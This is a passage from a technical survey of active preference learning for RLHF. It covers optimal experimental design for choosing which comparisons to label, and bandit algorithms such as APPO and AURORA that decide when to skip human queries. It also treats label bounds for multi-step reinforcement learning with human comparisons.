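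Many versions leave out p(1 − p) and use Σ, so the algorithm can plan every question before collecting any answers. But *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) points out that such a plan is not guaranteed to be optimal. Without p(1 − p), a pair like Lopsided looks as informative as a tie with the same standard error.

*G-optimal* design minimises the largest uncertainty about any pair in the pool,

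max √(zᵀΣ⁻¹z).

A simple greedy version labels whichever pair is currently most uncertain. In the table, that pair is Lopsided, even though hardly anyone would doubt which of its responses is better.

Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that D- and G-optimal design lead to the same plan if labels can be divided among the pairs in any proportions. When Σ is an average over labels, the average of the pairs' squared uncertainties, weighted by each pair's share of the labels, is always d, the number of features, whatever the shares are. The largest squared uncertainty therefore can't be below d, and the best plan brings it down to exactly d.

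In the earlier example with accuracy and brevity, the three kinds of pairs have z = (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1), and the best plan gives each a third of the labels. With nine labels, this split leaves an uncertainty of 0.47 about every pair. The original ten labels, nine of them on accuracy, left an uncertainty of 1.05 about the South African pair.

Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, extend the theorem to lists of responses that a labeller ranks. They also show that, even if the pool is infinite, at least one best plan uses no more than d(d + 1)/2 different lists, where d is the number of features. That limit is 55 lists for ten features, but about 8.4 million for the 4,096 features of the LLaMA model.

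### A pool in which random selection fails

Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, constructed a pool on which random selection fails. It has N prompts with two responses each. The feature difference between the responses is z = (1, 0) for every prompt except one, where it is (−1/2, √3/2). The true weights point midway between these two directions, so the first response is better by the same amount for every prompt.

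If the budget T is far smaller than N, random selection will almost certainly miss the exceptional prompt. In every labeled comparison, the preferred response then has more of the first feature. Maximum likelihood, restricted to weight vectors no longer than the true one, puts all the weight on that feature and so prefers the wrong response to the exceptional prompt. With 10,000 prompts and 100 labels, this happens with probability at least 98%, and the policy loses 9.2 in reward on that prompt.

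Two labels would have been enough, one on an ordinary prompt and one on the exceptional prompt. If both favour the better response, as they almost certainly will, maximum likelihood recovers the true weights exactly. An algorithm that always selects the most uncertain pair covers both kinds of prompt in its first two queries.

This result is weaker than it may sound, because Das and colleagues judge a policy by its worst prompt, and here that is one prompt in 10,000. The policy's average loss over all prompts is less than 0.001. Whether the loss on that one prompt matters depends on its subject, which might be a medical emergency or a piece of trivia. The construction also needs a pool much larger than the budget and labels with almost no noise.

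### What the designs guarantee

For their active rule, Das and colleagues prove that the loss on the worst prompt falls in proportion to 1/√T. The rule is the greedy one that asks about the most uncertain pair, except that it weights past comparisons by p(1 − p). Leaving out logarithms and a factor for the size of the weights, the number of labels needed for a loss of ε is about

d² / (κε²),

where κ is again the smallest slope (Das and colleagues use the letter for its inverse). The formula for random comparisons was d/(κ²ε²), so the dependence on κ is milder and the dependence on d is worse. With 100 features, an error of 0.1 and κ near 0.25, the active formula gives 4 million labels and the random one 160,000. This doesn't mean that active selection is worse, because the active formula covers every prompt in the pool, while the random one covers only the typical error on pairs like those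 already labelled. But it also doesn't prove that active selection saves labels in an ordinary pool.

Scheid and colleagues choose all the questions before collecting any labels, because they consider it unrealistic to wait for a labeller's answer before choosing each new one. The loss on the worst prompt again falls roughly like d/√T, and they prove that every algorithm that picks T pairs from a pool loses on the order of d/√T in some problem. So in the worst case, using earlier answers to choose later questions doesn't change how the loss depends on d or T. The result is little help in estimating how many labels are needed, because the constants in the two bounds differ by a factor of nearly 18,000.

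The guarantee needs a fixed pool. Scheid and colleagues show that if each prompt arrives with new responses, and the algorithm must choose a pair before seeing the next prompt, an unlucky sequence can keep the loss above a fixed level forever. For example, if only one prompt tests brevity, the algorithm gets only one label about brevity, however long it runs. With a fixed pool, it could collect more labels on that pair.

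Developers rarely want the same pair labelled hundreds of times. In *Active Learning for Direct Preference Optimization*, Kveton, Li and colleagues (2025) allow each pair only one label. Because of this limit, they assume that the best remaining pair is always nearly as informative as the best pair in the full pool, including pairs already used. They don't bound how wrong this assumption can be, and it would fail badly in a pool with only one pair about brevity, once that pair had been labelled.

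Kveton and colleagues treat DPO as if it could change only the policy's last layer. The DPO loss then becomes logistic regression on z, the difference between the two responses' last-layer features. Each comparison adds β² · p(1 − p) · zzᵀ to the Fisher information matrix, with p computed from the policy's own probabilities. Their algorithm greedily chooses comparisons to maximise the determinant of this matrix. They prove that the largest error in the predicted log-odds of any pair shrinks like d/√n, up to logarithmic factors, where d is the number of features and n the number of labels. This bound doesn't directly limit the reward that the policy loses.

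A second version of the algorithm chooses from pairs that people have already labelled, so that a model can be trained on less data. In a test with simulated labels and image features, it needed fewer than 8,192 pairs to reduce the largest error to the level that random selection reached with 32,768. This saves training time but no human effort, because the algorithm uses the existing labels to choose its pairs.

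For rankings of K responses, Mukherjee and colleagues bound the largest squared error by about K⁶d²/n. The factor K⁶ comes partly from the loose bound of Zhu and colleagues, so this result can't show that longer lists save labels either. If only the order of the responses matters, the expected number of wrongly ordered pairs eventually falls exponentially as labels accumulate, and it falls faster when the gaps are wide. Mukherjee and colleagues believe their design is nearly optimal but have no lower bound to prove it.

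They also tested it on a linear reward model with fixed text features, using labels from a simulated labeller whose preferences they had fitted to real data. On 2,000 questions from Anthropic's dataset, the design needed 300 comparisons to order the responses as well as random selection did with 1,000. The labeller followed the assumed preference model exactly, which favours any method built on that model.

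### Getting every preference the right way round

In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun instead aim for a fitted model that, with probability at least 1 − δ, picks the better response in every pair in the pool. They chose this target because a reward model can find the best of three responses and still put the other two in the wrong order, an error that a measure based only on the best response would not count.

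For this target, a confidence interval's position matters as well as its width. An interval of two standard errors either side of the estimate runs from 1 to 7 for Lopsided and from −0.7 to 1.3 for Close. The interval for Lopsided is three times as wide, but all of it is above zero, so the better response is already clear. The interval for Close includes zero, so it is still unclear which response is better. D- and G-optimal design do not account for the interval's position.

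Let H be the average Fisher information per label under some division of the labels among the pairs. After n labels, the standard error of a pair's gap is √(zᵀH⁻¹z/n). To settle the order, the standard error has to be small compared with the gap, so n has to be large compared with zᵀH⁻¹z/gap². The pair with the largest ratio takes the longest, and the best division makes this largest ratio as small as possible. Zhao and Jun call the result ρ*:

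ρ* = min over divisions of the labels, max over pairs, of zᵀH⁻¹z / gap².

This would be G-optimal design if it had no gap² in the denominator and no slopes in H. Dividing by gap² moves labels from lopsided pairs to close ones.

Their practical algorithm applies the same idea greedily. It asks about the pair with the largest value of

half-width of the confidence interval − |estimated gap|.

This is the last column of the table. A negative value means that the interval no longer includes zero and the order is settled.

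Zhao and Jun compare this rule with the greedy G-optimal one in a pool of d pairs, each testing a different feature. All the gaps are 1 except for one small gap ε. With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the pair with the small gap needs 1/ε² = 100 labels and each of the others needs about one. The G-optimal rule keeps the uncertainty about all pairs roughly equal, so it keeps labelling the easy pairs until the hard one is settled, using d/ε² = 10,000 labels in total. Zhao and Jun's greedy rule stops labelling each easy pair once its order is clear, so it uses d + 1/ε² = 200.

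With the true slopes, and enough labels to put every gap at least two standard errors from zero, the totals rise to about 160,000 labels for equal division and about 3,600 for the best division. The saving also depends on hard pairs being rare. If half of the gaps were 0.1, the totals without constants would be 10,000 for equal division and about 5,050 for the best division. If all of the gaps were 0.1, the greedy rule would save nothing.

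Zhao and Jun also prove a lower bound. Consider all the reward weights that would reverse at least one preference in the pool. A method that is reliable for any true weights has to collect enough labels to rule out all these alternatives. Any such method therefore needs, on average, at least

8κ · ρ* · log(1/(2.4δ))

labels, where κ is the slope at the largest gap in the pool. In the example with 100 pairs and δ = 5%, this is about 3,000. The bound is weaker for pools with very lopsided pairs, because 8κ is 1.6 if the largest gap is 1 but only 0.14 if it is 4.

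### The price of a guarantee

Zhao and Jun prove the advantage of their greedy rule only for pools like the one in the example. Their general guarantee is for a more complicated algorithm that works in rounds. In each round, it computes a design for the pairs whose order is still undecided, collects the labels, refits the model, and drops every pair whose estimated gap is clearly different from zero. It then halves the error tolerance for the next round. Apart from constants and logarithms, the main term in the number of labels is ρ*, which matches the lower bound if the gaps are limited.

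But the algorithm also needs a warm-up phase to roughly estimate the weights before it can compute its first design. This phase takes on the order of d²/κ labels, with very large constants. In the example with 100 pairs and δ = 5%, the formula gives more than 200 million warm-up labels, which makes the difference between 10,000 and 200 irrelevant. The developer also has to know a lower bound on the slope κ before the warm-up. In their own simulations, Zhao and Jun used only five warm-up labels per feature.

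The algorithm also has to collect many of its labels twice. Its formula for the confidence interval is valid only if earlier answers did not influence the choice of questions, but the algorithm uses earlier answers to choose them. After the last round, it therefore sends every question from the rounds to labellers again and fits the final model to the new answers alone. The greedy rule skips the warm-up and the relabelling, but its confidence intervals are then not guaranteed to be valid.

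### Should one look for near-ties or avoid them?

Zhao and Jun recommend near-ties because they are ambiguous. In *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024) instead prefer pairs with a large predicted gap. Bai and colleagues discarded weak preferences. Most of this disagreement comes from differences in how accurately the model estimates the gap, how different the responses are, and what the labels are for.

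A small estimated gap is a good reason to label a pair only if the estimate is uncertain. In one of Zhao and Jun's simulations, the pool had 60 easy pairs with gaps above 0.6 and 40 hard pairs with gaps below 0.1, and the hard pairs all tested nearly the same direction. A rule that picks the smallest estimated gap, ignoring uncertainty, used most of its labels on the hard pairs and gained little information about the other directions. It settled the order of far fewer pairs than any other method, including random selection. On real human labels from Anthropic's dataset, with a linear reward model on top of a fixed language model, the same rule started slowly and later caught up, while D-optimal design started well and then stalled. The greedy rule, which combines gap size and uncertainty, did well throughout.

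Near-ties also differ in how much information they give about the weights. With weights (2, 1) for accuracy and brevity, a response that is slightly more accurate and slightly longer might have z = (0.1, −0.2), while one that is much more accurate and much longer might have z = (1, −2). Both pairs are exact ties, but a label on the second gives a hundred times as much information about how people trade accuracy against brevity. Scheid and colleagues similarly point out that comparing two excellent responses with nearly identical features gives very little information, so looking for the best responses is a poor way to choose pairs to label.

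Das and colleagues warn against pairing a good response with a randomly chosen one, because such comparisons are usually lopsided. The same objection seems to apply to Muldrew and colleagues' advice to choose pairs with large predicted gaps. If a model predicts a gap of 4 and its probabilities are right, the label will contradict it only about 2% of the time. Their advice makes sense if the model is overconfident, because the pairs with the largest predicted gaps then include its worst mistakes. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) similarly uses the predicted gap to rank pairs that people have already called ties. A tie with a large predicted gap presumably shows that the model relies on something people don't care about. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) combined both approaches, selecting pairs first for uncertainty and then by predicted gap, and found that random selection was hard to beat.

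Which comparisons teach the most depends mainly on what the labels are for. Putting every pair in the right order takes many labels on near-ties, because small errors can reverse them. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) demonstrates this by replacing the true rewards with evenly spaced ones in the same order, which widens the smallest gaps. Accuracy rose substantially, especially when there were few labels and on the pairs that had been closest.

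A policy may not need that accuracy. In the example with 100 pairs, half of the 200 labels go to the pair with a gap of 0.1, and getting that pair wrong would lower the reward on one prompt by at most 0.1. The size of the gap in a lopsided pair can matter even when its order is certain. Under the KL penalty with β = 0.25, overestimating a gap by 1 multiplies the policy's odds of giving the better response rather than the worse one by 55. An algorithm that stops collecting labels on a pair once its order is clear isn't designed to correct such an error.

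Zhao and Jun leave open whether a reward model that orders pairs better also produces a better policy. In their closest test, reward models trained on human labels chosen by different rules each picked the best of eight new responses to each of 1,000 prompts. Two larger reward models generally rated the picks from the greedy rule's model above those from five alternatives, though some differences were within the margin of error. The experiment didn't train the language model that wrote the responses, so it didn't test what happens when a policy trains against these reward models.

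## When can the learner skip the human?

An algorithm with a fixed pool can look through all the pairs before it buys any labels. In a chat service, prompts arrive one at a time and each needs an immediate response, so the learner has to decide whether to pay for a human comparison on each prompt before seeing later ones. It can skip the comparison if it can already predict which response the person would prefer, but it needs a way to tell when its predictions are good enough.

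### Duels between responses

*Bandit* problems are named after slot machines. A gambler faces several machines, learns about each only by playing it, and wants to lose as little as possible while finding out which one pays best. In a *dueling bandit*, the learner picks two options at a time and sees only which one wins. In a *contextual dueling bandit*, it first sees a context that affects which option is best. For RLHF, the context is the prompt, the options are the possible responses, and a duel is a comparison. *Neural Dueling Bandits* (2024) describes the usual version, in which the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model and regret, the learner's total loss, measures success. A good learner's regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so its average loss per prompt shrinks towards zero.

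Saha and Gopalan (2020), in *Regret Minimization in Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits*, study learners that receive a label in every round. With d features and T rounds, one of their algorithms has a regret of about d√T, and they prove that no learner can guarantee less than about √(dT) on every problem. For ten features and a million prompts, d√T is 10,000, or 0.01 per prompt, but the learner uses a million labels.

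*Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) treats active learning as trying to keep both regret and the number of queries low. Unlike an ordinary bandit learner, one that skips a query may never observe what it lost in that round, and then it can't tell from that round whether skipping was a mistake.

Errors on rare prompts matter less under regret than under the worst-prompt targets used for fixed pools. If only one prompt in a million tests brevity, the learner may answer it badly, but that error adds to its regret only once in those million prompts.

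### How APPO decides whether to ask

Ji and colleagues proposed an algorithm called APPO (active proximal policy optimization) for this setting. It assumes a linear reward model with known features and rewards of at most 1. For each prompt, it goes through four steps:

1. Fit the reward weights to the labels collected so far.
2. Draw one response at random as a baseline. For every possible response, calculate the estimated reward gap over the baseline plus b times the uncertainty about that pair, and choose the response with the highest total.
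3. Compare the uncertainty about the chosen pair with a fixed threshold Γ.
4. If the uncertainty is at most Γ, give the chosen response without asking anyone, and leave the estimate and Σ unchanged. Otherwise, ask for a label and add zzᵀ to Σ.

With high probability, every pair's estimated gap differs from its true gap by at most b times the pair's uncertainty. Zhu and colleagues' pessimistic method subtracts a similar term because an offline learner can't check whether a response that looks good really is. APPO adds the term because it learns online and can check.

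Suppose b is 1 and Γ is 0.2. Response A has an estimated gap of 0.3 over the baseline with an uncertainty of 0.1, and response B has an estimated gap of 0.2 with an uncertainty of 0.3. Their totals are 0.4 and 0.5, so APPO chooses B, and it asks for a human label because B's uncertainty is above the threshold Γ. Suppose further labels leave B's estimated gap at 0.2 but reduce its uncertainty to 0.1. B's total is now 0.3, so APPO chooses A and skips the query because A's uncertainty is below the threshold. Including uncertainty in the total makes the learner investigate B while B might still be better than A, and stop once that is no longer plausible.

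The threshold test comes from *On the Interplay Between Misspecification and Sub-optimality Gap in Linear Contextual Bandits* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2023), which uses it for numerical rewards instead of comparisons.

### Why the questions run out

In the simplest case, each pair differs in only one feature, and by 1. After n labels on a feature, the uncertainty about such a pair is 1/√n. This falls to the threshold Γ after 1/Γ² labels, and the learner then skips every later pair that differs in that feature. With d features, it needs at most about d/Γ² labels in total, however many prompts arrive.

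Mixed pairs need a slightly longer argument, which uses the determinant of Σ. A label on a pair with uncertainty u multiplies the determinant by 1 + u². Since the learner asks only when u is above Γ, every query multiplies it by more than 1 + Γ², and n queries multiply it by more than (1 + Γ²)ⁿ. But if every z has length at most 1, each query adds at most 1 to the sum of the d eigenvalues of Σ. Their product, the determinant, is largest when they are all equal, so it can't grow faster than about (n/d)^d. Exponential growth eventually overtakes this limit, and the learner has to stop asking before it does. Up to a logarithm, this happens at

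n ≈ d/Γ².

APPO as published has a flaw. When a pair fails the test, the algorithm discards the chosen response, draws a new one from a separate policy that it also trains, and requests a label for the new pair. The proof assumes the labelled pair has an uncertainty above Γ, but the new pair may not. It can even consist of the same response twice, in which case the label adds no information and Σ doesn't change. Requesting a label for the pair that failed the test instead fixes the proof, and the regret bound below still holds.

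The choice of Γ depends on how far the chosen response can fall short of the best one when the learner skips a query. The chosen response has the highest optimistic total, which exceeds its true gap by at most 2b times its uncertainty. The best response's total is at least its own true gap. In a skipped round, the uncertainty is at most Γ, so the chosen response is worse than the best one by at most 2bΓ.

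Ji and colleagues then assume a *minimal gap*, Δ. Any response to any prompt is either exactly as good as the best one or worse by at least Δ. If 2bΓ is less than Δ, a response that loses at most 2bΓ can't be one of the worse ones, so it loses nothing at all. Since b grows like √d/κ, the threshold should be about κΔ/√d. Substituting this into d/Γ² gives d²/(κ²Δ²) queries, which Ji and colleagues write without κ as

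d²/Δ².

For ten features and a gap of 0.5, this is 400 labels. Skipped rounds then add no regret. In the labelled rounds, the loss is at most 2b times the uncertainty, and the squared uncertainties add up to only about d. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the total over n labelled rounds is at most about b√(nd), which gives a regret of

d²/Δ,

again without κ. In the example it is 200, as if the learner lost 0.5 on each of the 400 labelled prompts and nothing afterwards. Neither figure depends on the number of prompts. A service with a million prompts needs no more labels than one with a hundred thousand.

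The figure of 400 isn't a forecast, however, because it leaves out κ and the proof's constants. If rewards can differ by as much as 1, κ is 0.20, and including it raises the count to about 10,000. With all the constants, a 5% chance of failure, and features and weights of moderate length, the bound is roughly 900 billion. The counting argument is fairly tight, and most of the excess comes from the threshold, which the proof sets at about 0.00004 instead of 0.16. A developer would choose a much higher threshold than the proof does.

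The learner also needs the value of Δ in advance. If the threshold is too high, it can stop requesting labels while it still makes mistakes, and then repeat those mistakes forever. Ji and colleagues suggest finding a suitable value by grid search, but each value would normally need its own run with its own labels. Their experiments tested only ADPO, a version for language models that their theorem doesn't cover.

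### Asking only when the best response is in doubt

*Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning with Preference-Based Active Queries* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) introduces AURORA, an earlier algorithm that uses a different test. AURORA keeps every reward function consistent with the labels so far. When a prompt arrives, it finds the best response under each of these functions. If the same response is best under all of them, AURORA gives it without asking a person. Otherwise, it asks a person to compare two of the candidates.

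AURORA first picks among the candidates with equal probability, which gives it varied information. It also keeps a running upper estimate of its accumulated loss. Once this estimate reaches the order of √T, it starts to favour candidates with higher estimated rewards. This keeps its regret to about √(AT) on any problem with A responses per prompt, ignoring a factor for how complicated the reward functions are.

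APPO may request human comparisons for lopsided pairs with a large uncertainty, as G-optimal design does, but AURORA wouldn't, because every function it has kept favours the same response. AURORA also doesn't require a known Δ, since the functions eventually agree by themselves, and it isn't limited to linear rewards.

Its guarantee is nevertheless much weaker. Sekhari and colleagues prove a bound on the number of queries that, for a linear model and without logarithms, works out at about

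A³d⁵/Δ².

Ji and colleagues quote the bound as A³d²/Δ², but this omits a factor that grows like d³. With ten features (d), a gap (Δ) of 0.5 and only two responses per prompt (A), the full formula gives 3.2 million labels, against 400 for APPO. With eight responses, it gives about 200 million. A language model can produce so many responses that the bound is useless unless the developer first narrows the choice to a few candidates. APPO's query bound doesn't depend on A, but APPO must still search through all the responses to find the one with the highest optimistic total.

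This doesn't prove that AURORA would query the human more often. In the plain dueling bandit, which has no contexts, Sekhari and colleagues get a regret bound of A³/Δ, while the best known rate is A/Δ, so at least part of the dependence on A probably comes from their proof. They leave practical implementations to future work, and nobody seems to have run the two algorithms on the same prompts.

### How few labels could any learner use?

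Sekhari and colleagues also prove limits that apply to every algorithm. The argument compares two problems that are identical except for one response, which is worse than the best of the others by Δ in the first problem and better by Δ in the second. Telling the problems apart takes on the order of 1/Δ² labels involving that response, for the same reason that a small preference takes many votes to detect. A learner that requests far fewer labels behaves nearly the same way in both problems, so in at least one of them it must choose wrongly in a large share of the rounds, losing Δ each time.

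If the responses have nothing in common, the learner has to test each one separately, which takes about A/Δ² labels. APPO's bound of d²/Δ² is larger by a factor of A, because A unrelated responses need A features, so d equals A. Whether or not a learner can close that gap, both formulas are useful only if Δ is large enough.

A learner that must handle any gap has to trade regret against labels. An earlier version of the paper, *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries* (2023), states that if a learner guarantees a regret of about √A · T^(1−a) on every problem, it needs about T^(2a) labels on at least one. For example, with a million prompts and ignoring the factor of A, a learner that guarantees a regret of about 1,000 must label nearly all of the prompts on at least one problem. If it guarantees a regret of only about 32,000, it may need just 1,000 labels.

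APPO's fixed number of labels doesn't contradict this, because the hard problems in the proof have gaps that shrink as the number of prompts grows, whereas APPO's bound assumes a fixed Δ. With a million prompts, the hardest gap for a learner that must achieve the lowest possible regret is about 0.001 times √A. So the guarantee that a learner can eventually stop asking for labels depends on Δ staying well above such values.

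### Does the best response really stand out?

For many prompts, the best response doesn't lead the others by a fixed margin. Someone who asks for a birthday message could get thousands of good ones, and it would be strange if each were either exactly tied with the best or worse by a fixed margin. Sekhari and colleagues' main theorem even requires a single best response to each prompt. Ji and colleagues allow exact ties, but they still count a difference of 0.001 as a gap.

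The definition makes this worse, because Δ is the smallest gap over all prompts. Suppose each prompt has ten possible responses, with rewards drawn at random between 0 and 1. The gap between the best and second-best responses is 0.09 on average, but the smallest gap among 1,000 prompts is typically about 0.0001. With ten features, d²/Δ² is then 10 billion labels. The bound is still true but uninformative, since a learner that asks for a label on every prompt needs only 1,000.

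Ji and colleagues defend the assumption with data from UltraFeedback, where the smallest reward difference is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 10. They attribute this to users being unable to perceive subtle differences. But a GPT model supplied the scores, so the smallest difference probably reflects the steps of its scoring scale. The 0.5 figure also covers only the responses in the dataset, whereas Δ concerns every response the learner could give. Even if 0.5 were right, it would become 0.05 on the theorem's scale, where rewards are at most 1, and the 400 labels in the example would become 40,000.

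They also argue that if people can hardly distinguish a response from the best one, it can count as one of the best. This is a reasonable standard of quality, but it doesn't make the theorem apply. Rounding small differences to zero creates a gap, but the linear model requires rewards to be a weighted sum of the features, and the rounded rewards no longer are. Zhang and colleagues found that, with numerical rewards, efficient learning is possible when the linear model's error is below about Δ/√d and impossible when it is above. Treating a difference of almost Δ as zero can introduce an error of almost Δ. Ignoring constants, that is about three times the limit for d = 10 features and 64 times the limit for d = 4,096.

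The same result suggests that skipping is risky in general. With a gap of 0.05 and 4,096 features, the linear model would have to predict rewards to within about 0.0008. A real reward model can easily be off by more than that, for example because it doesn't account for whether a response sounds condescending. Once the learner stops asking humans, it gets no labels that could reveal the error.

### Settling for a small loss

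The argument for APPO remains useful without Δ. Before the gap enters the proof, it has already shown that a skipped round loses at most 2bΓ. A developer can choose an acceptable loss per prompt, ε, and set the threshold so that 2bΓ equals ε. The same counting then gives about d²/ε² labels and a total regret of at most about

εT + d²/ε,

where the first term comes from skipped rounds and the second from labelled ones. The table applies these formulas to ten features and a million prompts, leaving out κ, constants and logarithms.

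| Accepted loss per prompt, ε | Labels needed | Total regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 400 | 500,200 |
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 101,000 |
| 0.05 | 40,000 | 52,000 |
| 0.02 | 250,000 | 25,000 |
| 0.01 | 1,000,000 | 20,000 |

The first row uses the same 400 labels as before, but without the gap assumption the learner may lose 0.5 on every prompt. Accepting a loss of 0.05 per prompt saves 96% of the labels. In the last row, the learner saves no labels, and its regret is of the same order as that of a learner that always asks. Wu and Sun prove the same kind of tradeoff for tasks with many steps, with a regret of about T^(1−a) for T^(2a) queries. These exponents match the lower bound, so in the worst case a learner can save labels only by giving up some reward.

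Ji and colleagues object to targets of this kind because a policy that gives the best response half the time, and one worse by Δ the other half, keeps losing Δ/2 on average forever. They prefer a guarantee that mistakes eventually stop, which is stronger but depends on the gap Δ. If ε is small enough that users hardly notice the difference, most developers would probably accept the weaker guarantee.

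Sekhari and colleagues instead count the near-ties, letting T_ε be the number of prompts on which the best response leads by ε or less. Leaving out the other factors, AURORA's regret is at most about T_ε + 1/ε, and it makes at most about T_ε² + 1/ε² queries. The algorithm doesn't take ε as an input, so each bound holds for whichever value makes it smallest. The query bound helps if near-ties are very rare, but it grows with the square of T_ε, so near-ties on just 0.1% of a million prompts already bring it to a million labels.

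In the example with ten random rewards per prompt, a fraction of about 10ε of the prompts have a lead below ε, for small ε. The query bound is then (10εT)² + 1/ε², which is at least 20T for every choice of ε, so it never guarantees fewer labels than asking every time.

AURORA's test wastes labels when two responses are almost equally good, and tighter bounds would not fully fix this. If the responses differ by 0.001 in reward, the reward functions AURORA has kept may rank them differently for a very long time, so it keeps querying the human even though either response would do. APPO with an accepted loss of ε stops querying such pairs, but it uses labels on lopsided pairs whose order is already clear. AURORA already calculates an upper limit on how much any of its candidates could lose, and uses it to decide how to explore. Skipping the query whenever this limit falls below ε would avoid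 both kinds of wasted label and lose at most ε per skipped prompt.

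## Do tasks with many steps need more human comparisons?

So far, each comparison has been between two responses to one prompt. In robotics, games and long conversations, a learner acts many times before anyone judges the result, and each action affects what happens next. Theorists describe such a task as a *Markov decision process*. At every step, the learner is in some state and takes an action. The action earns a reward and leads to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. The sequence of states and actions in one episode is a *trajectory*.

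Suppose a robot carries drinks through a building with 100 positions. It has five possible actions at each position and takes ten steps per episode. Some floors are slippery, so moves sometimes end in the wrong position. A person watches recordings of two episodes and picks the better one. Most papers apply the Bradley–Terry model to the total reward of each episode's trajectory. With a linear reward model, a trajectory's features are the sum of its steps' features, so the feature difference z and the design matrix Σ work as before.

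The robot has to learn what its actions do and what people want, but it needs people only to learn what they want. It can find the slippery floors by driving over them and recording where it ends up. The main theoretical result on such tasks is that all of this exploration can happen without human comparisons. The number of comparisons needed then depends on how complicated the reward is, and a larger building doesn't increase it.

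### An interface that stands in for the labeller

*Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) takes an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, designed for numerical rewards, and puts an interface between it and the labellers. Like AURORA, the interface keeps every reward function that fits the labels so far. When the algorithm needs the reward of a trajectory, the interface checks whether these functions roughly agree on how much better the trajectory is than a fixed reference trajectory. If they do, the interface returns that number. If not, labellers compare the two trajectories many times, and the interface converts the share of comparisons the new trajectory wins into a reward gap.

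The algorithm needs exactly as many episodes as it would with real rewards. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of comparisons is at most

d² / (κ²g²),

where g is the error in the rewards that the algorithm can tolerate. For a standard algorithm that stores a value for every state and action, g is about ε/H, where ε is the acceptable loss per episode and H the number of steps.

The interface also works if people compare single steps instead of whole episodes. If the reward of a step is between 0 and 1, κ is 0.20. With ten features and an acceptable loss of 0.5 out of a possible 10, the formulas give 2 million episodes and 1 million comparisons. If the building has ten times as many positions, the number of episodes rises to 20 million, but the number of comparisons stays at 1 million.

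The number of comparisons can be very large even if it doesn't grow with exploration. If each of the 500 combinations of position and action has its own unrelated reward, d is 500 and the bound is 2.6 billion comparisons, more than a thousand times the number of episodes. Much of that number comes from looseness in the proof, since measuring each of the 500 rewards separately to the same accuracy would take only about 5 million comparisons in total.

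The guarantee also requires labellers who make mistakes at a known rate. Wang and colleagues show that if people always pick the better trajectory, it can be impossible to find the best policy. Suppose outcome A is better than B, which is better than C. One action always leads to B, while another leads to A or C with equal probability. The second action is better on average only if B is closer in value to C than to A, and perfect labels can't show this because they reveal only the order. If labellers sometimes err, the size of the gaps can be inferred from how often they do.

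### Collecting every episode before asking anyone

The interface still has to wait for people whenever its reward functions disagree. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this with an algorithm called REGIME:

1. Explore the environment without any reward until the learned model of it is accurate.
2. Use the model to find the two policies whose expected features differ most in directions that earlier choices left uncertain. Add this difference to Σ and repeat.
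3. Run all the chosen pairs of policies and send the recorded pairs of trajectories to labellers together.
4. Fit the reward weights and compute the best policy for them.

The second step uses Σ but no answers, so you can reuse the same recordings for several rewards, as long as each is linear in the features.

An earlier version, Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, in *How to Query Human Feedback Efficiently in RL?*, compares the cost with that of a 2021 algorithm by Pacchiano and colleagues, which collects a label for every pair of trajectories it explores. With S states and A actions, and leaving out H and constants, the two bounds on the number of labels are

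(S²Ad + d²/κ²) / ε² for the 2021 algorithm, and d² / (κ²ε²) for REGIME.

For the robot with ten features and total rewards of at most 1, REGIME's bound is nearly 200 times smaller. But REGIME needs more episodes than an algorithm that uses a reward to guide its exploration. REGIME's exploration takes on the order of S²A episodes, while the algorithm in Wang and colleagues' example takes on the order of SA, about 100 times fewer here.

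The advantage in labels disappears if each of the ten steps can earn a reward of 1. The total rewards of two episodes can then differ by 10, which lowers κ to 0.000045 and raises d²/κ² to about 49 billion. The S²Ad term, which REGIME removes, is only 500,000. Longer episodes therefore raise the bound steeply, even though exploration needs no labels. As with single responses, this dependence on κ is probably far too pessimistic.

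Zhan and colleagues suggest asking people to compare two actions in the same state instead. The relevant difference is then how much reward the robot loses by taking one wrong action and acting perfectly afterwards, which is usually far less than the total reward of an episode. If one mistake loses at most 1 unit of reward, κ is again 0.20. But the labeller has to imagine perfect behaviour from that point on, which seems much harder than watching two recordings.

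### A small share of a large number

Many RLHF systems improve a policy gradually, as PPO does. Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration-Driven Policy Optimization in RLHF*, analyse an algorithm of this type, PG-RLHF, which works in N phases. In each phase, people compare M trajectories from earlier policies with trajectories from a fixed baseline policy, and the algorithm fits a reward model to these comparisons. It then updates the policy T times without changing the reward model, and each update needs about M simulated samples. The total is NM human comparisons, or roughly one for every T simulated samples.

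In their experiment, N was 30, M was 2,500 and T was between 50 and 200. With T = 100, this gives 75,000 simulated labels and about 15 million trajectories, so people would label about 0.5% of the data. Du and colleagues think this ratio explains why Christiano and colleagues needed human feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions.

It explains the small share, but 75,000 is still a lot of labels for an environment with only 22 states and five actions. In the bound, the error from the reward model shrinks only with the fourth root of M, so halving it takes 16 times as many labels per phase, versus four times as many for the other two algorithms. A more accurate policy also needs a larger T, so the labelled share can fall while the number of labels rises. The theorem assumes that the baseline policy's trajectories differ enough from the others for the comparisons to be informative,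 and that simple functions of the features can approximate the value of each action.

### Why some of these algorithms can't run

REGIME's second step searches over all pairs of policies. If the robot chooses one action for each position, it has 5¹⁰⁰ possible policies, about 10⁷⁰. Ordinary planning chooses from just as many policies but doesn't check them one by one. It starts at the last step, finds the best action in each state, and works backwards. It can do this because the total reward is the sum of the rewards at each step, so the best action in a state doesn't depend on how the robot got there.

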